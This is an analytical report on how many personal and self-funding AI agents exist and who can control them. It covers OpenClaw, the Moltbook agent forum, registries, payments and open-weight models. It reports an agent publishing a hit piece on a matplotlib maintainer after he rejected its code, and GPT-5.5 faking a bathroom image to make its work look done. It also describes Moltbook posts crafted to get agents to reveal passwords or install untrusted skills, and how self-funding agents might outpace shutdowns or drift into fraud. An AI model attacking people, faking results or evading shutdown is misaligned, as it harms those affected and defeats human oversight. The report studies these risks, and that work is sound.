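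A version for companies came out a month later. Lin (2026) explains in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that the project began at OpenAI, which donated it to the foundation, and that OpenAI and Red Hat are testing it internally. He quotes an OpenAI employee who says an agent there called Androidclaw answers alerts in the team's channels, finds the code change behind a broken build, and can write and merge fixes itself. Yet Lin admits that the use of persistent agents "remains limited" and that most organizations' IT departments ban programs like OpenClaw by default. He is promoting a product meant to solve that problem, so he may exaggerate the bans, but he has no reason to understate how widely companies use OpenClaw.

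If he is right, companies had absorbed much of the project's staff and direction by the autumn, but not many of its agents. Where OpenClaw is banned at work, people may still use it without permission.

Model developers affected personal agents more directly, through prices. After Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover OpenClaw in April, costs doubled for owners who switched to paying per use, according to Huxiu. Steinberger said that relying so heavily on Anthropic's models had been a strategic mistake. Anthropic partly reversed the change in May. OpenClaw's August release made it easier for owners to leave any one developer, because it sets itself up with whatever they already have, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key or a model on the home computer.

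China's industry ministry had issued a security notice about OpenClaw by mid-February. Meanwhile, Tencent assigned full-time staff to maintain the program, and competitors such as KimiClaw and CoPaw attracted users with simple installation and cloud hosting. Huxiu counts 83 investments in Chinese agent companies in the first half of 2026, 131% more than a year earlier, but reports that enthusiasm fell sharply in the second half as large companies released cheaper office agents. When a Chinese hobbyist moves from a home installation to a hosted one, both the host and the authorities can reach them more easily.

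### Moltbook's agents and their owners

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. An owner installs it as a skill, which adds a step to the agent's heartbeat. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or post. The owner confirms the registration by email and with a post on X.

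Within weeks, Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a script. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers posts and comments up to October 6 and found only 184,909 agents that had ever written one, about 12% of the 1.5 million. Around 124,000 agents were active in the busiest week, and the weekly number then fell to less than a tenth of that.

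Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the owners very differently. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles by early March, nearly all with exactly one agent. They conclude that there were no bot farms, but their data don't show this, because one person can open many X accounts. The median account had no followers, and 71% had neither a profile picture nor a description. The 17,000 owners and the 106,916 accounts were counted on different dates and among different groups of agents, so the number of people who took part can't be determined from either figure.

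The site was still running in October, with about 10,000 new posts a day but only a few dozen new active agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that it had attracted investment interest from Meta. They also found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had gone silent by the time data collection ended on March 9. They counted an agent as silent after only two days without activity, but the later fall in weekly activity supports the général finding that most agents stopped participating.

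The decline in activity is indirect evidence about how many agents run unattended. If most owners had lost interest but left their agents running, the agents would have kept posting, and activity would have fallen slowly. Most owners apparently switched their agents off, disconnected them from Moltbook or stopped paying for the model. However, some agents may have continued with other tasks, and owners could easily have forgotten a few thousand of the agents that still post.

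Moltbook's operators also turned out to have considerable influence over agents in other people's homes. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six changes to the site's instructions:

- On February 8 the operators limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours. The average number of actions on an agent's first day fell from 33 to 4.
- On February 14 they banned cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum, and such posts there fell by 83%.
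- Around March 1 they rewrote the checklist and added a rule against posting merely because time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%.

General encouragement, such as advice to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. But several things changed at once in these weeks. Comments had reached 2.2 million in one day just before the February 8 limit, so activity would probably have fallen anyway. New agents also averaged 3.6 posts on their first day after the operators set a maximum of three, so some exceeded it. Still, the results suggest that a website can be a control point for personal agents that no employer or regulator reaches, at least while their owners let them follow its instructions.

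Strangers can exploit the same openness. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) classified 228,684 posts and found that 3,378 (1.5%) were malicious, including attempts to obtain passwords or get agents to install untrusted skills. A security specialist reviewed these posts by hand. A company might filter such text before its agents read it, but a hobbyist's agent depends on its model's training and whatever precautions the hobbyist took.

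### Li's test for human influence

People may have written Moltbook's most famous posts, in which agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness, start a lobster-themed religion and declare humanity obsolete. The site's database was open to anyone for a time, and people could post under any agent's name. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tries to separate the agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting, using only the times of their posts.

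Li's method assumes that an agent posts at more regular intervals when a timer triggers the posts than when a person does. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours have a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 0.8 hours, so the coefficient is 0.2. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a standard deviation of 6 hours, so the coefficient is 1.5.

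Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days and classified the 9,838 agents with at least five posts. Li ignored comments because agents write them in reaction to others.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's category | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
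| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li classifies the 15.3% of agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear. These percentages exclude the 82% of agents that posted too rarely to classify, so the autonomous group is only 2.7% of all agents in the data.

The method can misclassify an agent even when no human intervenes. The heartbeat wakes the agent at regular intervals, but the agent doesn't always post. If it posts at each check with probability *p*, independently of earlier checks, the coefficient of variation of the time between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its checks scores 0.71 and counts as mixed. It must post at more than three-quarters of its checks to score below 0.5.

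Changing the timer can raise the score further. On February 5, midway through Li's 14 days, Moltbook changed the recommended interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted every four hours for two days and then every half hour for one day would have a coefficient of about 1.2, and Li would classify it as human-influenced even though it had followed its timer perfectly. An owner closing the laptop at night would have a similar effect.

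Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same statistic for the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of their study. They found that 99 had irregular timing, with a coefficient above 0.7, but concluded that these agents were automated because they acted in bursts with typical gaps of under four minutes. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. Their data include comments and Li's don't, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but irregular timing clearly isn't enough to show that a person is typing.

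Li tests the method mainly against a shutdown, when Moltbook went offline after the security breach and reset every agent's login. In one passage, Li reports that human-influenced agents returned first, because 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. In another, Li reports that the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2% to 47.9% in the days after the restart, because agents on a timer "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people did. The percentages could both be correct because they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other. If every agent needed its owner to log it in again, an early return shows only that the owner was paying attention.

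The dates of the shutdown are also uncertain. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the methods section are 68 hours apart. The 44 hours would fit if the shutdown started a day later, on February 1. But Li's data include 101 comments from February 2, when the site should have been offline under either start date, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity on February 1 and 2. Li finished the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

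Li's best-known result, that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, is weaker than it sounds. Li could classify only four of the six agents that first posted on these themes by their timing, three as irregular and one as mixed. Four classifiable agents picked at random would include no regular ones about 51% of the time. Better evidence that people staged much of the activity is that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first ten days, typically 12 seconds apart when they commented on the same post, and that the site let people post as agents.

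The bigger problem for forecasting is what "autonomous" means here. Regular timing indicates that an agent runs on a timer, and most such timers are owned by someone. As 10a Labs points out, the human owners wrote the files that set their agents' personalities and posting rules. They also pay for the model and can switch the agent off. An owner may read a very regular agent's posts every evening, or may have forgotten about a script that posts very irregularly. Li's 15.3% is therefore not an estimate of how many agents are unattended, and the 54.8% is of little use for estimating how many are supervised.

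### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The difficulty of finding an owner matters more when an agent harms someone. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, published an account called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. According to Willison's summary, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun had proposed a small performance improvement to the library. The proposal was obviously AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

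Willison mentions the account's name and a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in its profile, which suggest that the agent runs on OpenClaw but don't identify its operator. Public traces also don't show whether the operator asked for the attack, approved it or didn't know about it when it appeared. Willison takes the reply as a sign of the agent's autonomy, but an angry operator could have requested it in one sentence.

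If an employee had behaved this way, Shambaugh could have complained to their manager. He could refuse the agent's code, but he couldn't stop the agent or contact its operator directly. GitHub could have suspended the account, the blog's host could have removed the post, and the model's developer could have cut off access if the model was rented. But each would first have had to learn of the problem, and none of these steps would have told Shambaugh who was responsible. An identifier linking the account to a legal person would have helped if GitHub had required one before accepting contributions from agents.

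A single agent carried out the attack, which harmed one person's reputation. The attack therefore barely affects any count of agents, whether of stars, downloads or active accounts, and would not change a forecast of the organizational share. How much Shambaugh could do about it depended on whether anyone could trace the agent to its operator, and there is still no figure for how often personal agents can be traced to their operators.

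## Agents that pay for themselves

Somebody presumably paid for the model behind crabby-rathbun, the account that attacked Shambaugh, and could have ended the agent by stopping payment. Nobody can end a self-funding agent this way, because it pays its own costs. The number of self-funding agents that can exist depends mostly on how much an agent earns, how much it costs to run, and how long it lasts before somebody shuts it down.

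### Two conditions for lasting without a sponsor

Qu and colleagues put the economics into two inequalities. To fund itself, an agent needs an expected revenue *R* that at least equals its running costs over the same period, such as a day or a week:

E[*R*] ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

- Inference is the cost of running the model, which for a rented model means the price of its tokens.
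- Tools are the outside services the agent pays for.
- Cloud covers rented machines and storage.
- Transactions are the fees for sending cryptocurrency.
- Retries are the tokens and calls the agent wastes on failed attempts.

An agent that meets this condition can still disappear if its host switches it off. To survive that, it needs copies elsewhere, and new copies have to appear faster than old ones are shut down: λ(spawn) > λ(takedown), where each λ is a daily rate.

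Meeting the persistence condition doesn't guarantee survival. In the standard birth-death model, a line that starts with one copy dies out with probability *d*/*b*, where *b* is the rate at which each copy produces new ones and *d* is the rate at which each disappears. If copies appear twice as fast as hosts remove them, the chance of dying out is 50% when starting with one copy and about 0.1% when starting with ten. But the model assumes that shutdowns are independent, and a single decision can affect every copy. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June, every agent that relied on them lost access at once.

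The two conditions are also connected, because copies cost money. Suppose a new copy costs $30 to set up and earns $2 a day more than it spends. It has to run for 15 days to pay for one replacement, and an agent that only breaks even can't pay for any. Hosts can therefore make it impossible for agents to afford to persist by shutting them down sooner, even if they never catch all of them.

### How many jobs a day?

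Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about $1 an hour, which the Chinese developer MiniMax reports for its M2.5 model in some configurations. An agent running all day would therefore cost about $24. If clients pay $30 for each job they accept, the agent needs an average of 0.8 accepted jobs a day to cover that cost. It must attempt 32 jobs a day if its success rate is 2.5%, or about three if the rate is 25%.

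The 2.5% comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on freelance projects such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare each agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Manus, the best agent in the original results, met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

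The best score has since risen more than sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 still led the leaderboard in late July 2026, though newer models may well score higher. Some reports put Fable 5's score at 16.1%. The Chinese news site Ifeng explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, and that the score would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the others.

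With a score of 15.8%, the $1-an-hour agent would need to attempt about five jobs a day. But no system is known to combine that price with that score. A more capable agent costs more to run. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) put the cost of an agent built on OpenAI's model at just under $6 an hour.

| Cost per hour | Success rate | Attempts needed per day at $30 a job | Time available per attempt |
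|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2.5% | 32 | 45 minutes |
| $1 | 15.8% | 5 | 4.7 hours |
| $1 | 25% | 3 | 7.5 hours |
| $6 | 15.8% | 30 | 47 minutes |

A better comparison uses the spending limit the testers set for each agent. Scale Labs originally set it at $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety raised it to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. An agent's expected income from one attempt is its success rate multiplied by the price of the project.

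| Agent | Success rate | Spending limit per project | Expected income at the mean price ($633) | Expected income at the median price ($200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, 2025 | 2.5% | $30 | $16 | $5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $40 | $13 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $53 | $17 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 | $32 |

If every agent spent its full limit, only Opus 4.8 would cover its costs, and only at the mean price, which a few expensive projects pull up. Actual spending was lower, because the Center for AI Safety chose limits that most projects would not reach, so Fable 5 may have broken even too. An agent with a lower score may be closer to supporting itself than the best-scoring one. The Center for AI Safety also found that success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer, so an agent might do better with a few large commissions than with many $30 jobs.

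### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's largest omission is the work of finding clients. It counts only jobs that somebody has already given the agent, and a freelancer who fails five jobs out of six would soon struggle to get another. The index also excludes projects that involve direct contact with clients. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index's tasks are self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could do a whole profession's work.

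An agent could protect its reputation by submitting only its good work, if it could tell which work was good. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. Adding a second agent as a critic helped. But an automated judge the center built to replace human evaluators passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed, so a client who opened the file would want a refund.

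Prices can also change. Huxiu reports in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) that Upwork's management said AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects there fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Contracts for generative AI and creative work grew by 90% year over year in the first quarter, but average income per contract fell by 13%. Many clients now use a chatbot to make small translations and posters themselves. This is a serious problem for the $30 job, because someone who can run an agent for $1 an hour has little reason to pay another agent $30.

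Some work pays better. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. But according to Huxiu, nearly half of the AI-related IT projects on Upwork call for expert experience, which an agent without a track record would struggle to prove.

An agent may also not control the money it earns. Qu and colleagues note that agents have no legal identity, which makes it hard for them to use ordinary banks. If a platform pays only verified people, someone must lend the agent an account, and that person can keep the earnings. Even an agent that earns enough to cover its costs may therefore depend on a person to pay them.

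Few tests measure income and spending together. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests spending through 304 tasks in which agents must decide when to use a cheap tool, pay for a better one or give up. It scores each agent by the weaker of its results on tasks that reward spending and tasks that reward saving, so an agent can't do well by always being frugal. The benchmark is useful for testing budgeting, but it doesn't measure whether anyone would buy the agent's work.

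### Registries and machine payments

Selling to other agents would avoid some of these obstacles. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for a blockchain-based market, describes agents that sell services, receive the income in their own wallets and automatically spend part of it on computing and on hiring other agents. Buyers in such a market need a way to pay and a way to find trustworthy sellers. Two systems already offer these, and both publish records that anyone can count.

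The payment system is x402. An agent requests something from a server, such as market prices. The server replies with the web's standard code for "payment required" and the price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment. A third party called a facilitator then checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar.

The records contain hundreds of millions of such payments, but *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this count is not a reliable measure of adoption. The facilitator covers the network fee, and the blockchain doesn't show who controls either wallet, so someone can make a service look popular by paying themselves thousands of times at almost no cost. The 11.64 million payments that Jin and colleagues counted in a month have the same limitation.

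Sellers can list themselves through ERC-8004, the agent registry discussed earlier. It has three parts. The identity registry gives each agent a number, records the wallet that receives its payments, and links to a file that describes its services. Registration requires a small fee but doesn't require a working agent. The reputation registry lets any account except the agent's owner or authorized operators leave a score. The third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet running on the main networks in May 2026.

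*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* is the first study of the registry across several blockchains. It covers all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
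| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The study's abstract describes the services as "live", but the researchers checked only whether each agent's file listed a service. Many entries are also near-copies. Of the 98,702 agents with a usable description, 77% use one of the 50 most common texts. On Ethereum, 446 transactions registered almost half of all the agents in batches.

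Reviews don't help a buyer much. At least 98.7% of them on each blockchain came without proof of a payment or a completed task. On Base, a single review costs about a quarter of a cent and can move a typical agent's average score above 90 out of 100. The researchers flagged reviewers as coordinated if the same account had first funded their wallets. This suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since strangers who use the same currency exchange could share a first funder. The researchers also found groups of wallets that reviewed one agent after another with the same scores and labels, which is harder to explain innocently.

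The researchers classed 0.9% of registrations, or about 1,560, as "genuine", meaning that the agent had a more complete file than the median and its owner had done something with it after the initial setup. Another 49.5% were essentially empty, and 47% had a complete file that nobody had touched again. Even if every genuine agent funded itself, the total would be tiny next to the several hundred thousand OpenClaw agents that probably ran at the spring peak.

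However, the "genuine" label reflects how much attention an owner gives an entry. An agent that worked, earned money and never needed its owner would be counted in the untouched 47%, along with abandoned templates. The 0.9% is therefore a poor guide to how many agents run without their owners, though it is a reasonable guide to how many owners look after their entries.

Earnings are better evidence than registrations. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that the researchers could trace to them, the median agent received $0.70 over about 100 days, and the mean was $16.74. Even the mean would not cover one day of operation at $1 an hour. These figures leave out payments made to shared wallets or through an intermediary account, so some agents earned more, and an agent that sits idle between requests can cost far less than $24 a day. But nothing in the registry suggests that self-funding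 agents are common. Registration counts mostly reflect how cheap it is to register. A better measure would be the number of agents that receive regular payments from buyers unconnected to their owners.

### Truth Terminal and its patrons

Truth Terminal, the best-known agent with money of its own, got it by attracting attention online rather than by selling services. Hu and Rong describe how Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, created the chatbot as a performance art experiment. It ran a social media account that drew attention with provocative posts, and it asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Supporters then launched a cryptocurrency in its honor called GOAT, which briefly reached a market value of $1 billion.

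That billion was the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, not income, and a large sale would have lowered the price. The $50,000 matters more for control, because at $1 an hour it would run an agent for more than five and a half years without any customers. An agent with a large enough gift doesn't need to break even, and its donor can't stop it by withholding the next payment. Such an agent isn't self-funding as defined here, since gifts aren't earnings, but a planner would face much the same problem.

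How independent such an agent is depends on who holds the keys to its wallet. Qu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as managing its own wallet, but an agent can do that while a person keeps a copy of the key. If Ayrey has a copy, he can empty the wallet, and Truth Terminal is a personal agent with a wealthy backer. If nobody does, no person or organization pays for the agent, but the other three questions about control still have answers. Ayrey is publicly known as the creator and could be asked to answer for it. He or anyone else could supervise it by reading its posts. The social network could close its account, and its host could switch it off.

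Spore.fun, a platform where agents can create other agents, goes further in restricting people's access to the keys. According to Hu and Rong, it runs agents in a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't read, and the person who launches an agent can't control or end it alone. Each agent starts by issuing a digital coin and is funded by what buyers pay for it. People still supply the money, but as speculators rather than sponsors. Qu and colleagues consider most such projects fragile because they depend on this one income source. If buyers lose interest in novelty coins, the agents all lose their funding at once.

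A more ordinary case comes closer to meeting the break-even condition. Qu and colleagues cite a developer, Benavides, who reported in 2025 that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about ten cents a post and $29 a day, slightly above the $24 in the calculation. But this is one person's account of one week, and the money presumably went to him rather than to the agent.

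### Will such agents matter?

Qu and colleagues answer five objections to their claim that self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term. Their answers are more convincing about whether such agents can exist than about how many there will be.

One objection is that developers have little reason to build something they can't control. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent that depends on no single platform is harder to disrupt and so earns more in the long run, and that some people will release one as an experiment, as others released Bitcoin. Truth Terminal began as an experiment, so the second argument is convincing. The argument about profit is unconvincing because a developer can spread an agent over several platforms and still keep the key. Qu and colleagues themselves expect versions that share income with the developer to come first.

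The objection about cost is harder to settle. In 2024, METR examined how agents outside human control might support themselves and found no decisive barrier to large numbers of them. METR has since begun to measure an "expenditure horizon", the spending level at which an agent becomes more expensive than a person for the same task. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports results from a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where each gain of about 1% made by people costs an estimated $2,500. With up to $10,000 to spend, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained 1 to 1.5% and stayed cheaper than people up to a few thousand dollars. Recent agents can therefore compete with people on cost in at least one well-defined task.

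Qu and colleagues concede that cost explains why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but they argue that running costs are falling and that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field or some of the time. Costs are falling for competitors and clients too, however, and the Upwork figures suggest that prices fall with them. A self-funding agent's one advantage in such a market is that it can survive on zero profit, while a company's agent has to earn something for its owner. But many buyers will pay extra to deal with a company, which can sign a contract, offer a refund and be sued. The argument shows that cost won't rule these agents out everywhere, but it gives no reason to expect many of them in lawful work.

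Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady income could drift into spam or fraud because unlawful work may pay better, even if its developer never intended it. Safety training makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Shutdowns for lack of money would also favor the agents that drifted, since honest agents that didn't earn enough would stop running.

Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies, platforms and governments cannot fully prevent self-funding agents, because agents can spread across providers and countries. Central control therefore "affects prevalence, not existence". This is a large concession for a forecast, which has to estimate prevalence. If hosts and payment services can keep self-funding agents to a few hundred, they will barely affect any count of agents.

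Their reply about the law has a similar weakness. They argue that liability deters only people who can be found, and that an agent may outlast its owner's involvement. That is true after launch, but deterrence works before launch, while the owner is still involved. The law can also be enforced against hosts and payment companies, which can be found. They cite Truth Terminal and Spore.fun as evidence that people go ahead anyway, but both projects have publicly known creators. The projects show that the law hasn't yet forbidden such experiments, but they aren't evidence that it couldn't discourage them.

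If control and law keep these agents rare, they are worth worrying about only if a few can do serious harm. Qu and colleagues argue that they can, citing early malware and botnets, which began at the fringe and did lasting damage. The earlier coverage example also supports this, since one agent in a hundred accounted for much of the expected harm. These precedents show that rare software can do great damage, but not that self-funding agents will. An agent that sells logos for $30 has access to little besides its own wallet, and if it fails, it runs out of money. The dangerous agents are those that earn their income by causing harm, because each success pays for the next attempt.

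## What the spread of open-weight models shows

An agent that rents its model can lose it overnight, as many did when Anthropic withdrew two models in June. An agent that runs on its owner's downloaded copy can't. This suggests a simple argument for expecting independent agents to multiply:

1. Anyone can download capable weights for free.
2. Downloads are rising fast.
3. More and more agents will therefore run outside any organization's control.

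The first two steps are true, with some qualifications. The third doesn't follow, because few downloads lead to an agent, and many agents that use open-weight models work for companies or run on rented machines.

### What download counts measure

Developers publish most open-weight models on Hugging Face, whose logs are the best record of how the models spread. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the full weekly history from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts only one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, which leaves 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

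Most of these downloads were of models that could not run an agent. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, up from 326 million in 2023. The mean rose much faster, from 827 million to about 20 billion, because of a few very large models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, has about 7,000 times as many parameters as the median download. In the study's sample of the most popular models, only about a fifth of 2025 downloads were for models that generate text. The other models do things like classify text, make images or process speech.

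*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked only the 1,500 or so most prominent open language models. Their cumulative downloads rose sixfold, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, because the researchers removed unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from later data. About 75% of the downloads were for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

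Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so a company's automated tests can add many downloads a day. DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million downloads by May 2026, but people running it at home can account for very few of them, because its 671 billion parameters take up over 330 gigabytes even at half a byte each.

Download counts can also greatly understate use, because a host may download a model once and then run it for thousands of customers. Lambert and Brand give the example of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025. By January it was producing 27% of the open-model tokens they tracked on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, but it did not have a comparable number of downloads.

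### From a download to an independent agent

The number of independent agents resulting from *D* downloads is *D* × *r* × *a* × *s*, where *r* is the number of running models per download, *a* is the number of agents per running model, and *s* is the share of those agents that are independent.

Suppose a million downloads lead to 50,000 running models, there is one agent for every ten running models, and 30% of those agents are independent. That gives 1,500 independent agents. Nobody has measured any of these three factors. If each could be three times higher or lower, the result could be anything from about 60 to about 40,000.

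A sixfold rise in downloads means six times as many independent agents only if the other factors stayed the same, and they probably didn't. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the 2.04 billion downloads, and Lambert and Brand attribute its lead mainly to its smaller models. Small models are cheap to run, but automated tests also load them most often.

### Who runs open-weight models

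Companies use open-weight models widely, but often only for trials. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers around the world (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). Among developers who add AI to their applications, 79% use open models and 71% use closed ones. But only 51% of those using open models run them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

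For closed models, the production rate rises with company size, from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while for open models it rises only from 53% to 57%. More money and staff therefore don't seem to solve the problems holding open models back. Mozilla reports that the most common complaint was the cost of computing, at 27%, followed by security and compliance at 26% and maintenance at 24%. Only 17% complained that the models weren't good enough.

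Hobbyists have no compliance department to satisfy, but they also have nobody to maintain the system. The survey covers professional developers much better than hobbyists, so it can't show which of these matters more for hobbyists. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that open models will spread in repetitive work such as back-office automation. If so, much of the growth would be in organization-controlled agents.

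Researchers are another large group of users of open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of papers from 2026 that relied on a single model family used an open-weight one. Few of the experiments in these papers would leave behind a lasting agent.

OpenRouter has the best public data on the use of models through hosting services. Tunguz, an investor, reported in June 2026 that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be matched to a named model. In August, according to Mozilla, eight of the top ten models by tokens were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of them.

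These shares are too high to describe the whole market. Large customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can buy directly from the developer, while people who want to compare many hosts have a reason to use OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues did not rely on OpenRouter's data because its selection of models and user base are limited. They cite a November 2025 study by Nagle and Yue in which closed models accounted for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. The difference from Tunguz's figure may partly reflect real growth in the months between.

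A bigger limitation for estimating the split between organizations and independent owners is that OpenRouter's data don't show whether a customer is a bank or a hobbyist. However, the data show that many people who choose open-weight models still rent the machines, so a company could see or stop their agents.

The best evidence that people run models at home is the popularity of repackaged models. Volunteers and small organizations convert large models into compressed versions that need less memory. Longpre and colleagues found that one such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of all downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. It prepares models for LM Studio, a program that runs them on personal computers. Many people evidently try models at home, though the download count doesn't measure how many connect them to tools and leave them running.

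The largest known wave of personal agents, those running on OpenClaw, didn't depend on open weights. Their owners relied heavily on rented Claude models in the spring. Independent agents can therefore multiply without any new open-weight release, and a rise in downloads doesn't necessarily mean many more such agents.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open weights affect what independent agents can do more than how many exist. An ability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can monitor its use. It becomes available without that oversight when an open-weight model gains the same ability.

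Raschka measures this delay by counting the days from when a public closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The delay was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon Ergo. The figure reported earlier for K3.1 Pro is 93 days because it was measured on December 3, and the gap keeps growing until a better open-weight model comes out.

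Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates based on its own index. AISI, the British government's AI security institute, tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Barry later made the same kind of comparison for the model's successor, GLM-5.3.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
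| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | August 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo at release | 64 and 175 days |

The estimates show no clear trend. Epoch AI measured the general gap twice and found that it had grown slightly, while AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

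The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, even without meaning to, so the private ones are probably the better guide.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every *d* months, and open models are *L* months behind, closed models can complete tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as open models can. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, which gives a ratio of 1.74. With a doubling time of four months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.1.

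### When an ability becomes available without oversight

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of how the dates work. The relevant ability is its general level, measured by its score of 337 on the index Raschka used.

| Date | What happened | Who could cut off an agent with this ability |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached this level | Anthropic |
| October 23, 2026 | Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own service | Anthropic or Moonshot, each for its own customers |
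| November 4, 2026 | Moonshot released the weights | A host, for agents on its machines, but no model developer for agents on a private server |
| By about September 2027 | A model on a home graphics card reaches this level, if past trends hold | The owner |

The last date is a projection. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware were at most a year behind the best closed models.

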